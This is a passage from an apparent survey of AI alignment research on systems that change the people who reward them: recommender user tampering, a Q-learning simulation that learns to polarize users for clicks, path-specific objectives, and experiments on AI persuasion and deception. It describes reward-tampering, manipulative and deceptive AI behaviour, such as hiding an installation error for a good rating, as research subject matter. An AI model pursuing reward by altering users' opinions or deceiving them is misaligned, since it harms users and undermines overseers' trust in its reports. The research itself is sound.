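Carroll and colleagues point out that adding up Bob's scores from before and after his conversion assumes that scores from different cognitive states are on the same scale. A defender of real-time reward needs this assumption to argue that, if Bob's scores are right, converting him is best because he gains more afterwards than he loses at first. In the paper's example, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 afterwards. The person prefers inaction in both states. Yet over three steps, the plan with the highest real-time reward is to influence them twice and then stop, which earns 0 + 20 + 25 =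 45, compared with 15 for leaving them alone. The plan earns more only because the influenced person gives everything higher scores.

Perhaps Bob should object more strongly when he has more years of conspiracy theories ahead of him. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating without end.

Another option is to give priority to what a person would want under ideal conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that the goal should be what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, among other improvements. This would give direct learning a fixed target. Carroll and colleagues doubt this target could be reached, because nobody can put a person in those conditions and ask them. Inferring the answer from ordinary feedback would require separating people's preferences from their moods, mistakes and biases, and they know of no convincing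 method for doing this at scale. They also suspect that there may be no single correct answer.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this worry doesn't apply when people's preferences change because they learn what they wanted all along. An assistant can then aim at the underlying preferences, as direct learning does. The worry does apply when people's values drift, or change by choice or through a transformative experience, because the later values are then no better informed than the earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise holds that how to treat shifts in people's moral judgments depends on their cause. Later judgments should count if they express views that have become well formed, but there is a case for keeping the earlier ones if people are no longer weighing all the information.

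Some later work argues against giving too much weight to what a person wanted earlier. In the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), tying an AI more strongly to users' past preferences consistently made the population worse off. The paper draws on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. The paper suggests that the AI should update its picture of the user quickly, which partly offset the harm in the model. But quick updates would also pick up any change the AI had caused, which is the problem counterfactual reward is meant to solve.

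Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they propose limiting it. A system would try to improve a person's estimated well-being over time, subject to several constraints. One caps the conflict the system may create between the person's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values. Another, called reflective endorsement, caps how much the person would regret what happened, judging by the preferences they have at the end.

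Reflective endorsement would protect Derek, who regrets becoming a poet, but not Bob, who is glad that the system turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran also want limits that keep influence from becoming manipulation, and they want people's beliefs to stay grounded in evidence. Those requirements would have to protect Bob. Designers would then need to say which ways of changing his mind count as manipulation, and they could not settle that by asking him afterwards.

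## A recommender that changes its users

Developers can train a news feed by giving it one point per click, without star ratings or any model of what readers value. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that such a feed can raise its reward by changing what its users think, even if the program that counts the clicks never changes. They call this user tampering and say that the known remedies for reward tampering offer no quick fix for it.

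### From recommendation to opinion to click

In the model, a recommender shows a user one post at a time. It observes only a record of which posts it has shown and which the user clicked. After each recommendation, the software updates the record and gives the recommender a reward if there was a new click.

A user's click record leaves out the opinions and interests that affect later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appeared in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's opinions and interests, which the recommender never observes.

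As in the recommender diagram by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, there are now two ways to earn reward:

- recommendation → click record → reward
- recommendation → opinion → later click record → later reward

The designers want only the first. The second may give the recommender a control incentive on the user's opinions, even though the reward rule is fixed and the record of clicks is accurate.

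Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering in two stages. It is *learnable* if the recommender can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's later opinions. A trained recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect later opinions. Learnability is necessary for exploitation but doesn't guarantee it, because training may never find a strategy that increases reward this way.

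The second definition covers more than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that can show clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but leaves users disillusioned with the feed. A recommender that plans far enough ahead will avoid clickbait. If recommendations couldn't disillusion anyone, the same training would produce a recommender that used clickbait. Under the definition, the recommender that avoids clickbait is therefore exploiting user tampering, at least if trust in the feed counts as an opinion. The definition covers any system whose choices depend on its power to change people, whether or not the changes are bad.

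### Is the user part of the reward process?

Kasirzadeh and Evans place the user of a recommender in the environment, not in the reward function, even though users decide whether a recommendation earns a point. The reward function is a short piece of code that turns clicks into numbers. Users' opinions affect how likely a recommendation is to lead to a click, which makes them a hidden setting of the transition function, the part of the model that gives the probability of each next state. Changing those opinions is therefore "transition tampering".

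Everitt and colleagues seem to disagree. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They count this as present-day systems tampering with their reward process, provided the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content.

A recommender can tamper with the reward function's input, as Everitt and colleagues define it, even if Kasirzadeh and Evans are right that the function itself is untouched. Everitt and colleagues' "reward process" includes both the reward function and the way information reaches it. If likes are supposed to indicate useful content, a feed that makes people like useless content tampers with the input by changing the relationship between usefulness and likes. Everitt and colleagues also say that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from a standard model of states, actions and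 rewards alone, because someone first has to decide which part of the environment to interpret as the reward function.

Carroll and colleagues make a third choice, treating each click as the user's own evaluation of a post by the standards the user has at that moment. A recommender that maximises total clicks therefore maximises what they call real-time reward, the objective that favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

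| Source | The user's opinion is | A click is | The problem with changing the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Part of the environment | An event that the reward rule counts | The system changes how the world responds to it |
| Everitt and colleagues | Part of the reward process, if the task is to serve useful content | An indication that the content was useful | Likes stop tracking usefulness |
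| Carroll and colleagues | The current setting of the user's own reward function | A score given by that function | Earlier and later standards may disagree about whether the change was good |

Calling a user's opinion part of the reward rule rather than part of the environment doesn't change what the recommender does. It gets the same clicks from the same posts, and those posts still affect clicks by changing the user's opinion. But the label affects the choice of remedy. If opinion is a setting of the reward rule, designers can try holding it fixed when they score future posts. If it is part of the environment, protecting the rule doesn't help, and designers have to change what the system is rewarded for.

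Kasirzadeh and Evans point to a difference between reward tampering and changing a user's opinions that relabelling doesn't remove. In the standard account of reward tampering, the rule has an intended setting that the agent's actions can't change. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, for example, the user wants diamonds throughout, so anyone can still say what the correct rule is after the agent has flipped the tiles. A reader's political opinions have no such reference value. The recommendations themselves change those opinions, and the designers have no correct version to restore.

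### Which remedies carry over

Taken literally, current-reward-function optimization does nothing here, because a click counter already has the same setting at every step.

Kasirzadeh and Evans consider whether designers could instead use the remedies to protect the user's opinion. They rule out three of these: TI-considering agents, direct learning and counterfactual reward. Everitt and colleagues' guarantees for all three assume that the intended reward rule is uninformative, meaning that it doesn't influence what happens next in the environment. A user's opinions do influence what happens next, because they determine clicks, which go into the record that the recommender observes.

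Designers can't easily remove this link. Past clicks carry information about users' opinions, but without them in the record, the recommender can't learn which posts lead to more clicks later, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning.

This argument shows that the guarantees lapse, but it doesn't prove that every recommender built on these designs would manipulate people. When the assumption fails, an agent may have an incentive to influence opinions to get information rather than easier clicks. The missing reference value looks like the bigger obstacle, especially for direct learning, which needs a fixed set of intentions to learn about.

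The fourth remedy, the TI-ignoring agent, does not need the assumption if it plans as though it will never observe later settings of the rule. For a recommender, this amounts to the redesign by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, which rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think this might work in principle, but the model goes out of date. Suppose a user becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed and starts clicking on the few political posts it shows. A recommender using the old model will keep showing very few of them. Simpler objectives have a similar problem. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) warns that a fixed stand-in for long-term value can become outdated as users' interests change.

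The designers could refit the model to recent clicks, but those clicks also reflect whatever the feed has done to the user. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining may not release someone whose preferences a system has already locked in, since that person may express the same preferences again. The designers need a model that follows the changes a user would have gone through anyway and ignores the ones the feed caused. This is close to counterfactual reward, one of the remedies Kasirzadeh and Evans had ruled out, and they say that building such a model needs more research.

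Political clicks can also rise when the user hasn't changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a category rarely shows them that category, so it collects little evidence to correct the mistake. If a temporary campaign puts more of the category into the feed, the user clicks, the recommender detects the existing interest, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. So a user who clicks on more politics this month may have developed an interest independently, acquired it from the feed, or had it from the start. A good preference model should respond to the first and third but not the second, and the click log may look the same in all three cases. Randomized experiments can estimate a feed's average effect across many people, but they can't determine why one user's clicks rose.

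### Thirty recommendations

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to test whether a standard learning algorithm would discover user tampering. In each episode, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to one simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It gets 1 point per click, discounted by only 0.1% per step, so later clicks count almost as much as early ones.

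There are five types of user, each defined by the initial probability of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The simulation also has a built-in polarization effect. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. They capped the probabilities at 0.75 because users who clicked on everything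 from their own side seemed unrealistic.

Because of this effect, the recommender can get more clicks by tampering with the user. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender has already identified the user as strong-left. Showing only left-wing posts gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing one right-wing post first loses an average of 0.3 clicks, since the user clicks on those only 10% of the time. But it also raises the probability for left-wing posts from 0.40 to 0.44, which makes up the loss after eight more recommendations. Seven right-wing posts raise the probability to the cap of 0.75. The recommender then gets an average of 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18 clicks.

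The simulated recommender had to learn all this from the counts of posts shown and clicked. It used tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every combination of counts and choice of source. Industrial systems mostly use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward. The proof requires the learner to observe everything that affects what happens next, and this recommender couldn't observe opinions. But repeated training runs consistently ended with much the same policy.

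They then tested the trained recommender in 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, though these users were unlikely to click on them. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which the users had become much more likely to click on. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The same phases appeared with types of user that were absent from training, including one who started with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing posts.

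The recommender treated the centrist user differently, mostly showing posts the user already liked. The polarization effect applies only to users who start on the left or right, so the recommender couldn't change this user's opinions. The centrist is a rough control, because the same algorithm with the same reward showed few posts against a user's taste when doing so brought no later benefit.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender's rewards with those of two simpler recommenders. One always chose sources at random. The other, loosely modelled on a multi-armed bandit, chose at random for the first ten recommendations and then always used the source with the best click rate so far. This second recommender earned about as much as the trained one. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because it suggests that training produced a manipulative policy when much less manipulative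 ones would have earned similar rewards.

But the comparison is imperfect because the bandit-like recommender also benefits from polarization, though only by accident. About three of the ten random recommendations come from the side the user opposes, and with a factor of 1.1, three such posts would raise the strong-left user's probability from 0.40 to 0.53. Testing for exploitation as defined would require a comparison with the same learner trained where posts don't change opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations. The stretch of unpopular posts in the second quarter, and its absence for the centrist, are good evidence for that inference.

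A simulation like this can show that an ordinary algorithm, with a fixed reward rule and no instruction to manipulate anyone, will learn to change users' opinions if doing so increases its reward. It can't show that this would work on real people or how much a feed would gain from it, because the researchers built the polarization effect into the simulation. They acknowledge that the environment is highly abstracted and suggest testing more realistic users, longer episodes and deep Q-learning. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built a related simulation whose rewards deliberately encourage manipulation, and likewise says that it is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

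### Planning ahead

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the risk arises when the recommender both learns how one recommendation affects the success of later ones and measures success by engagement. They suggest splitting the system into several models that represent different parties, such as users, content creators and society. All of these models could plan ahead except the one that represents users and is optimized for engagement.

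Many deployed recommenders may already lack the first feature. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), industry systems commonly predict how likely a user is to briefly engage with each item, then show the items with the highest predictions. Such a system doesn't give up clicks now to get more later. *RecoMind* (2025) describes switching an existing system to reinforcement learning as costly and risky.

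But companies have good commercial reasons to look further ahead, and some recent systems do. *Impatient Bandits* describes a method by Maystre and colleagues that values a recommendation partly for the lasting listening habits it may create. The method is designed to earn reward by changing users, and many listeners would probably welcome the result. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization* describes a system that rewards near-term behaviour that helps predict whether users will keep coming back, and reports significant gains in engagement and retention in long-running tests with real users.

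As with *MONA*, a short horizon is only a partial safeguard. It would rule out the strategy in the simulation, because that strategy takes many steps to yield a higher reward. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of models in which one irreversible change to the user is possible. They prove that a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the changed user yields a higher average reward. But a recommender with a short horizon will use clickbait, because users become disillusioned too late to affect its choice. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

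### Evidence from real feeds

Later field experiments give weak support to the polarization effect in the simulation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, reports that political attitudes did not become less polarized when researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources on Facebook and Instagram. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of this and several other changes to those feeds as robustly null. These results suggest that designers shouldn't assume the polarization effect is large or universal. They don't refute the finding by Bail and colleagues, since showing fewer like-minded posts is different from showing many opposing ones.

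There is better evidence that feeds can change opinions in other ways. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of policy and news questions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky. Partisanship and hostility between the parties did not change detectably.

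Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow more conservative activists, and that people kept following those accounts after returning to a chronological feed. This may help explain the null results from Facebook and Instagram, where one experiment also turned the algorithm off for people already used to it. The explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

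This experiment is evidence that recommendations can change opinions. It is much weaker evidence that changing opinions increased engagement. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among those who switched the algorithm on, but the algorithm also chose posts with nearly five times as many likes on average, which could explain the whole rise. The result also doesn't resemble the simulated strategy. X's algorithm showed people more conservative posts and their views moved in that direction, whereas the simulated recommender pushed people away from the posts it showed. An algorithm that only picks popular posts could have had the same effect on opinions without having learned that changing them increases engagement.

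Stray and colleagues tested whether changing people's feeds could make them less polarized. Their browser extension re-ranked, added or replaced posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election, using five methods meant to encourage constructive contact or better information. Across 9,386 participants, the five methods together reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. A less polarizing feed did not reduce use on X, so the simulation's link between polarization and clicks may not hold everywhere. But the effects are small, and participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

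## Marking a person's preferences as protected

Designers can remove a recommender's incentive to change its users' opinions by making sure its reward doesn't depend on those changes. Everitt and colleagues did this by redesigning a recommender to earn reward for clicks predicted by what later work calls a frozen preference model.

To keep the feed's influence out of the model, they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the recommender offered it alone. An ordinary click log is unsuitable because it includes that influence. Suppose users click on calm posts 15% of the time, and on angry posts 10% of the time at first but 30% after they have read several. A model of the original user would score calm posts higher. A model trained on the log might put angry posts at 20% and score those higher, which would reward the recommender for a taste the feed created.

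### Scoring an action as though the person had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea. They divide the world into a protected part, Z, and everything else, S. For a news feed, Z could be the user's political opinions, while S covers things like the click log and how often the user visits. An ordinary learner scores an action by all the reward that follows, including reward that arrives because the action changed Z. A path-specific objective scores an action a by

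U(a, π; Z_ā)

This is the total reward the system would get if it took action a now and followed policy π afterwards, while the protected variables developed as they would have after a default action, ā. Subtracting the reward from the default action gives the path-specific effect, which is the part of the action's effect that does not pass through Z:

U(a, π; Z_ā) − U(ā, π; Z_ā)

The subtracted term is the same for every a, so both formulas rank actions in the same order.

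Suppose a provocative post has a 10% chance of a click and would raise the user's chance of clicking on each of the next ten posts from 20% to 30%. The default is a harmless post with a 20% chance of a click and no effect on opinion. An ordinary learner scores the provocative post at 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.1 expected clicks and the harmless one at 0.2 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.2. The path-specific objective scores the provocative post at only 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.1, so the recommender shows the harmless one. But if the provocative post had a 25% chance of a click, it would score 2.25, so the recommender would show it for the immediate click and the user's opinion would still change.

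The method deletes the arrows in the causal influence diagram from the system's actions and the rest of the world into later values of Z. No path then leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the system has no control incentive on Z.

Under a path-specific objective, a recommender gains nothing by changing its user's opinions or by preserving them. If it were instead rewarded for keeping those opinions (Z) constant, it would have a reason to keep the user away from newspapers or friends who might change their mind.

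### Choosing the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how the protected variable would have developed:

| Method | Source of the estimate | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a policy the designers trust | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | A rule for how the variable usually develops | Knowledge of its natural tendencies |
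| Fixed state | The variable's recorded value | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. Whichever of the three is used, the estimate must not depend on anything the action affects, or the incentive will return. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. If designers use the system's real behaviour as the default, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

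How the fixed-state method treats a person depends on when the designers measure that person's opinions. If they measure them again before each decision, the objective ignores only the changes that the next action would cause. Earlier changes are already part of the baseline. If they keep the measurement from the day the user signed up, past influence never enters the baseline, but neither does anything the user has since learned or reconsidered. This second version has the same lock-in problem as the initial-reward objective.

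Experiments alone can't measure a path-specific effect, except over a single step. For example, a post might keep a user reading for an extra hour. The hour produces more clicks that evening, which should count toward the post's score. It also exposes the user to arguments that change their opinions, and the resulting change in their clicks the following week shouldn't count. To score the post, designers need to know how many clicks they would get from a user who read for the extra hour but has the opinions of someone who didn't. A randomized trial can't provide this, because each user either stays or leaves. The same problem arises whenever an action affects something that then affects the reward both through Z and by another path.

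Designers can get around this with further assumptions, which they can build into a simulator but can't verify for real users. Milder assumptions are sometimes enough to bound the effect. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, provided the action can't influence the estimate. But a system with an inaccurate estimate serves the user badly, because it chooses posts to suit someone with different opinions.

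The designers also have to observe Z, at least in part. This is easy for the settings of a reward program, which they can read from the computer's memory, but hard for beliefs and other psychological states.

### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path beside a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the protected variable.

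| Action | Result if the person is on the path | Result if the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; 0 points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and takes the short path, earning 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective and a fixed baseline scores its plans as though the person will still be in the way after barging. Under that scoring, barging doesn't open the short path, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1 point. The researchers also scored both agents with an 11-point penalty for barging, which neither agent's objective included. With the penalty, the ordinary agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

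In this example, designers could simply put the penalty in the reward. The path-specific objective is meant for cases like political beliefs, where they wouldn't know what to penalise.

In another version, the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short path, because the fixed baseline now put the person in the river. Its average reward rose to 1.43, and its average score with the penalty was 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent that ignored the open path would have scored lower on both measures.

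The same flexibility is less desirable when the protected variable is an opinion. If a recommender accidentally turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then measures his opinions again, it will serve him conspiracy theories from then on. Its objective gives it no incentive to convert him, but also none to undo the conversion or stop benefiting from it.

### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives on a simulated recommender, using an environment that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike designed in 2020. The environment has 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and each click earns 1 point. Users who click become more loyal, which makes them more likely to return. All users become more interested in the kinds of article they see.

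A population of small neural networks learns to recommend articles in this environment. Every ten steps, the researchers replace the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. This can favour networks that have made their users' tastes more predictable, even if the networks' own training does not reward this.

The researchers protected preferences but not loyalty, because they assumed that a service may build loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change people's tastes. They then recalculated the scores that decide which networks to copy, using each of the three baselines. The fixed-state baseline used users' starting preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have developed if the recommender had chosen articles at random. Under the state baseline, each user's favourite kind of article became slightly more attractive at every step.

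Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Recommendations stayed about as accurate, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Training time increased by less than 15%.

Preferences still drifted, because the simulated users always come to like what they see. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive to change preferences does not reduce this remaining drift, which is a side effect of good recommendations.

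A remedy from the 2020 work, regularly moving the networks between groups of users, ran into the same problem. It reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but later it made recommendations more accurate and preferences ended up drifting more.

Because the researchers built this drift into the environment, the experiment can't show how much would remain with real readers. They also couldn't score the final preferences as they had scored the barging, because they didn't know which preferences would be desirable. Their treatment of loyalty is debatable too, since loyalty in the simulation rises with clicks whether the user is well served or just hooked. A designer worried about users who depend on addictive games might want to protect loyalty as well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to protect is ethically complicated.

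### Earlier proposals in the same terms

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier proposals are special cases of their method:

| Proposal | Protected variable | Value used in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | The process that generates reward | The result of a separate draw from the current policy |
| Counterfactual reward | The setting of the reward rule | The setting people would have chosen under a safe policy |
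| Current-reward-function optimization | The setting of the reward rule | The present setting |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | The preferences the model has learned |

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed systems that ignore their effects through a chosen channel. Her proposal mostly concerned single decisions, while a later version covers sequences in which protected and unprotected variables affect each other.

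The match is inexact because decoupled approval uses the policy being trained as its baseline, while Farquhar and colleagues say a baseline shouldn't depend on that policy. This kind of dependence caused problems for decoupled Q-learning.

Most of the earlier proposals also assume that people's intentions stay fixed while the machinery around them can change. If a system can change the intentions too, some of these proposals no longer offer protection. The clearest case is direct learning, which is safe only if the agent cannot alter the rule the user intends. If the trip assistant can persuade its user to want whatever is easiest to book, its message can affect its reward by changing the user's intentions.

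A TI-considering assistant instead has an incentive to stop the user from changing their mind. For example, it might hide news of airport delays so that the user never tells it to give more weight to punctuality. A TI-ignoring assistant has neither incentive. Counterfactual reward could also work, but collecting the data to predict how the user's beliefs would have developed might require showing people the messages the designers are worried about.

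Designers protect reward machinery because they can't enforce a penalty for changing it, and they protect preferences because they can't agree on which are better. This lack of agreement makes stability, the assumption that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, much harder to check for preferences. Engineers can check a reward program by letting the system work normally for a month and comparing the program with the original. They could also measure how a person's preferences changed over that month, but they couldn't decide whether the change was harmful without an agreed ranking of preferences.

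### How easily people change

Farquhar and colleagues find stability plausible for isolated reward programs and for political preferences under competing pressures, but the two are protected in different ways. Isolation keeps all influence away from the program. Competing pressures do reach the person, and protect them only if the pressures roughly balance or the person has learned to resist them.

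In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI can deliberately move political opinions, using nearly 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy questions. Talking to an AI system for about 14 minutes moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. Elite debaters who had practised against the AI moved it by 9.7 points.

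The AI lost its advantage over these debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Persuasion seemed to depend more on the number of claims than on their accuracy.

In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

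Political attitudes are therefore open to deliberate influence, at least for a while. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Competing pressures may have pulled people back towards their earlier views, or people may have forgotten what the AI told them.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler influence under more natural conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant and instructed one group's assistant to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question,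 the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who did encounter the covert arguments. A passing mention is probably much less persuasive than a long conversation full of information. The group with the covert persuader also rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

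Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in real-world use.

Neither experiment measures stability, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, and stability concerns unintended influence. The comparison groups also talked to chatbots, so if using an assistant gradually changes everyone's opinions, the change would occur in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. To measure stability, researchers would need to compare people who use an assistant that hasn't been told to persuade with people who use no assistant. They would also have to track many opinions over a long period, since they couldn't know in advance which would change.

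The small effect that Velez and colleagues found is still indirect evidence for stability. They chose basic income partly because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. If deliberate arguments change those opinions only slightly, accidental remarks will probably change them even less.

But accidental influence could be much more frequent than the covert arguments were. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda, lists political bias and excessive agreeableness among the ways chatbots change users' views, often without the users noticing. An assistant can be agreeable in every conversation. And if the most popular models share a bias, they push users' views in the same direction, so the competing pressure has to come from somewhere else.

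The experiment on X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer to testing stability. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became noticeably more conservative, and if the algorithm was only picking popular posts, that influence was accidental. People disagree about whether the change was harmful, which is why designers wanted to protect political opinions.

Political opinions may also be more stable than the judgments that assistants are trained on. Newspapers, parties and friends try to influence a person's politics, but hardly anyone tries to influence what that person expects from a trip assistant, so the user learns what a good answer looks like mostly from the assistant's own answers. If those are always long and confident, the user may come to prefer such answers, with little outside influence to correct this.

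### Protecting beliefs and informing people

Protecting preferences doesn't stop an assistant from earning reward by deceiving people, as in the failed driver installation, so designers might want to protect beliefs as well.

The difficulty is that a useful assistant has to change people's beliefs. Suppose the trip assistant learns that a strike has cancelled the user's train. If it warns the user, they take a bus and give the trip four stars. If it doesn't, they are stranded at the station and give the trip one star. Ordinary training therefore favours the warning by three stars.

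Now suppose the designers protect the user's beliefs by holding them fixed as they were before the message. The score is then calculated as if the user still expects the train to run and goes to the station whatever the assistant says. The warning, silence, and a false promise that the train is on time all earn one star. This removes the reward for lying, but it also removes the reward for useful information, because both work by changing what the user believes.

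The user's feedback becomes less useful for the same reason. If they score the assistant based on what they believed beforehand, one that found a cheaper fare gets the same score as one that didn't look.

Beliefs are hard to separate, which makes it difficult for designers to protect only some, such as political ones, and leave beliefs about trains and fares open. When the assistant explains why the trains aren't running, the user may change their mind about the rail union. Preferences also depend on beliefs. A user who learns that airport hotels are noisy may stop wanting to stay in one. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is hard to use partly because real situations are difficult to divide into separate variables.

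A policy baseline could avoid freezing beliefs. The default policy might be to send the user a plain report of departure times, prices, cancellations and errors, and the score would use the beliefs the user would have formed from that report. The assistant would then gain nothing by hiding or announcing a cancellation, because the score is calculated as if the user had read the report. So separate software would have to send the report to the real user. The assistant would also get no credit for explaining things better than the report does. If designers could build software that reliably reported everything important about the assistant's work, they would already have solved much of the problem of supervising it.

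A narrower option is to allow most changes in belief and target deception. According to a definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), one agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
- the other agent falsely believes the statement;
- it does not believe the statement itself.

Hiding the installation error to get a good rating meets all three conditions if the assistant knows the driver doesn't work. The strike warning doesn't meet all three, because it is true. The definition also excludes falsehoods the assistant believes and true statements chosen to leave a misleading impression without causing any specific false belief.

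In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids this process by deceiving them. By this distinction, the assistant could argue for a flight, provided the user could check its reasons.

People may not be good at such checking, though. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed some models to argue for the theory and others to argue against it, and told them they could lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative and collaborative than those that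 debunked them. Training on those ratings would have favoured the models that misled people.

Telling the models to use only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, so a constraint on accuracy can prevent a lot of harm without stopping a model from informing people. But someone other than the user may have to enforce it, because Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A fact-checker can compare claims about public policy with published sources. An assistant's account of its own work, such as whether it compared every flight, is harder to check unless the designers keep a separate record of what it did.

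The user could also see a summary of how a message is meant to change their beliefs before deciding whether to read it. This would help only if the summary were honest and less persuasive than the message. Reading the summary would also take more of the user's time, and it would miss any influence the assistant didn't intend.

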